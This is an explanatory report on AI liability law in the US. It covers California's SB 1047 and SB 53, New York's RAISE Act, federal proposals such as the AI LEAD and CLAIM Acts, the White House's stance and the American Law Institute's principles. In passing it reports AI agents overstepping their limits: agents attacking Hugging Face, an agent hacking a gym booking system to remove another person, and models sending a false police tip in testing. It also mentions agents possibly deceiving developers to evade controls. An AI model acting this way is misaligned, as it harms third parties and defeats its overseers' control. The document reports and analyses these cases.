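In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have created a general duty of care for developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. They would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that it regulated the largest models even when their uses were harmless and ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous.

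A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which replaced the duty of care with duties to disclose. Faegre Drinker's *California’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025) summarises it as requiring large AI companies to report safety standards and catastrophic risks. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. The original bill would have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law follows California's approach.

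| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a plan for catastrophic risks and follow it | Publish a plan and follow it |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
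| Can victims sue under it? | No | No | No |
| Status | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

SB 53's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must write a plan for managing catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The plan must also cover risks from models that the companies use only internally. This matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before any release.

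Even so, SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report that attack. Most of its categories of reportable incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the attack caused none of them. The break-in would probably have counted only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

A $1 million fine also gives a developer little reason to spend $50 million on a precaution. SB 53 works mainly by making companies commit publicly to a plan, which a victim can then use in a negligence case to show which precautions the developer itself considered necessary.

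Congress may replace these state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Trahan's office explains in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that large developers nationwide would have to follow published safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits. The draft would also override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

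### Three liability proposals in Congress

| Proposal | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Reasonable care, with strict liability for some defects | Introduced in September 2025 and sent to committee |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Recklessness, as Hawley described it | Announced in autumn 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Strict liability | Discussion draft of October 2026 |

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would settle by statute whether an AI system is a product. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compares AI to a faulty toy car, whose maker can be sued if the toy hurts a child. The bill, the US Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), covers developers in section 101 and deployers in section 102.

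Under the bill, developers would be liable for defective designs, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product and unreasonably dangerous defects. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a law firm's note, points out that the bill replaces the word "manufacturing" with "development or process used to produce". This change could help courts deal with faults that arise in training. A victim could win by proposing a reasonable alternative design, or without proposing one if the developer's design was manifestly unreasonable.

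The bill would make deployers liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* adds that a deployer could ask a court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and solvent. Victims could therefore sue the deployer when the developer is bankrupt or out of reach. The bill would also apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the injury happened earlier. Companies could fairly object that they cannot go back and take precautions for models they have already released.

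Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy wrote the AI Agent Accountability Act in response to the hacking incidents of 2026. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), the bill would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and criminal penalties for hacking would apply to both in some cases. On 1 October, Graham wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) that the senators had introduced the bill, but a day later LaCasse wrote in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that they planned to introduce it.

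Recklessness normally means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, which is harder to prove than negligence. But *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill as covering developers that fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, which sounds closer to negligence.

An incident in Australia shows how the standards differ. Axios reports that a man asked an AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. The man was hardly reckless if he expected the agent to join a waiting list. The developer was reckless only if it knew that its agent was likely to do such things and released it anyway. Under strict liability, the man's expectations and the developer's knowledge would not matter, and the person who lost the place would only have to show what the agent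 did.

Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act takes the stricter approach. According to Stanciuc, it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Third parties need help most because they never chose a developer's product or agreed to its terms. Trahan has published the draft only for discussion.

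Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, proposed a compromise to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. According to LaCasse, his proposal would let victims of AI hacking sue developers and deployers under the main federal computer crime law, and impose strict liability only for deaths and serious injuries. This would limit the burden on developers, but victims who lost money or data would still have to prove fault.

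### The White House's preference for existing law

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, agrees. President Trump has gone further and said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of control (Eastland, 2026, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

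There is a reasonable case for relying on existing law, since courts can apply old principles to new technology without waiting for Congress. Ohm praised the common law for that flexibility. Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has sued several AI companies, told Axios that existing consumer-protection and product law can address much of the problem. His firm benefits from such lawsuits, but several have already got past the early stages.

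Legal experts who spoke to Eastland doubted that existing law was strong enough, citing the lack of precedents on how careful developers must be and how they should divide responsibility with the people who deploy their agents. According to Stanciuc, Weil warned that nobody might be liable under current law when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it. His warning is most convincing for criminal law, which often requires intent. In a civil case, a victim can still argue that the developer was negligent, and California's AB 316 stops the developer from using the model's autonomy as a defence.

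Existing law also cannot solve the problem of a company that causes more harm than it can pay for. Much of that law is state law, so Congress could weaken the lawsuits the administration is relying on if it overrides state rules on AI without protecting ordinary injury claims.

On 9 October a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. It acted after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing. The task force threatened consequences but did not specify them. Such an order may lead developers to disclose incidents sooner, but it gives a court no rule for deciding how much an injured person should receive or from whom.

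### The American Law Institute's principles

The American Law Institute, which wrote the 1998 *Restatement* on defective products, is making the most detailed attempt to work out what existing law requires. In October 2024 its council approved a project on civil liability for AI, led by Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan. They are writing principles instead of a restatement because courts have decided too few AI cases to restate. According to the institute's materials, the project covers only bodily injury and property damage, not defamation, privacy or copyright.

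In Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), Geistfeld describes the aim of the principles as finding "what existing law, properly adapted to this new technology, would require". He compares the problems of proof to those in cases about medicines and toxic substances, where courts also have to reason from probabilities. Since Ramakrishnan defends negligence and Geistfeld has criticised broad strict liability, the principles seem unlikely to make developers pay for every injury their systems cause.

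The American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* includes, among the people it lists, lawyers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, as well as Calo, Bryan Choi and Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who upheld the verdict against Meta and YouTube. The companies have an interest in the result, but they also know how developers test and release models.

The project was still in development in May 2026, so lawyers could not yet cite a final text. The institute shares its working documents only with members and participants. Courts will not have to follow the final text, although many adopted the 1998 *Restatement*'s test of a reasonable alternative design.
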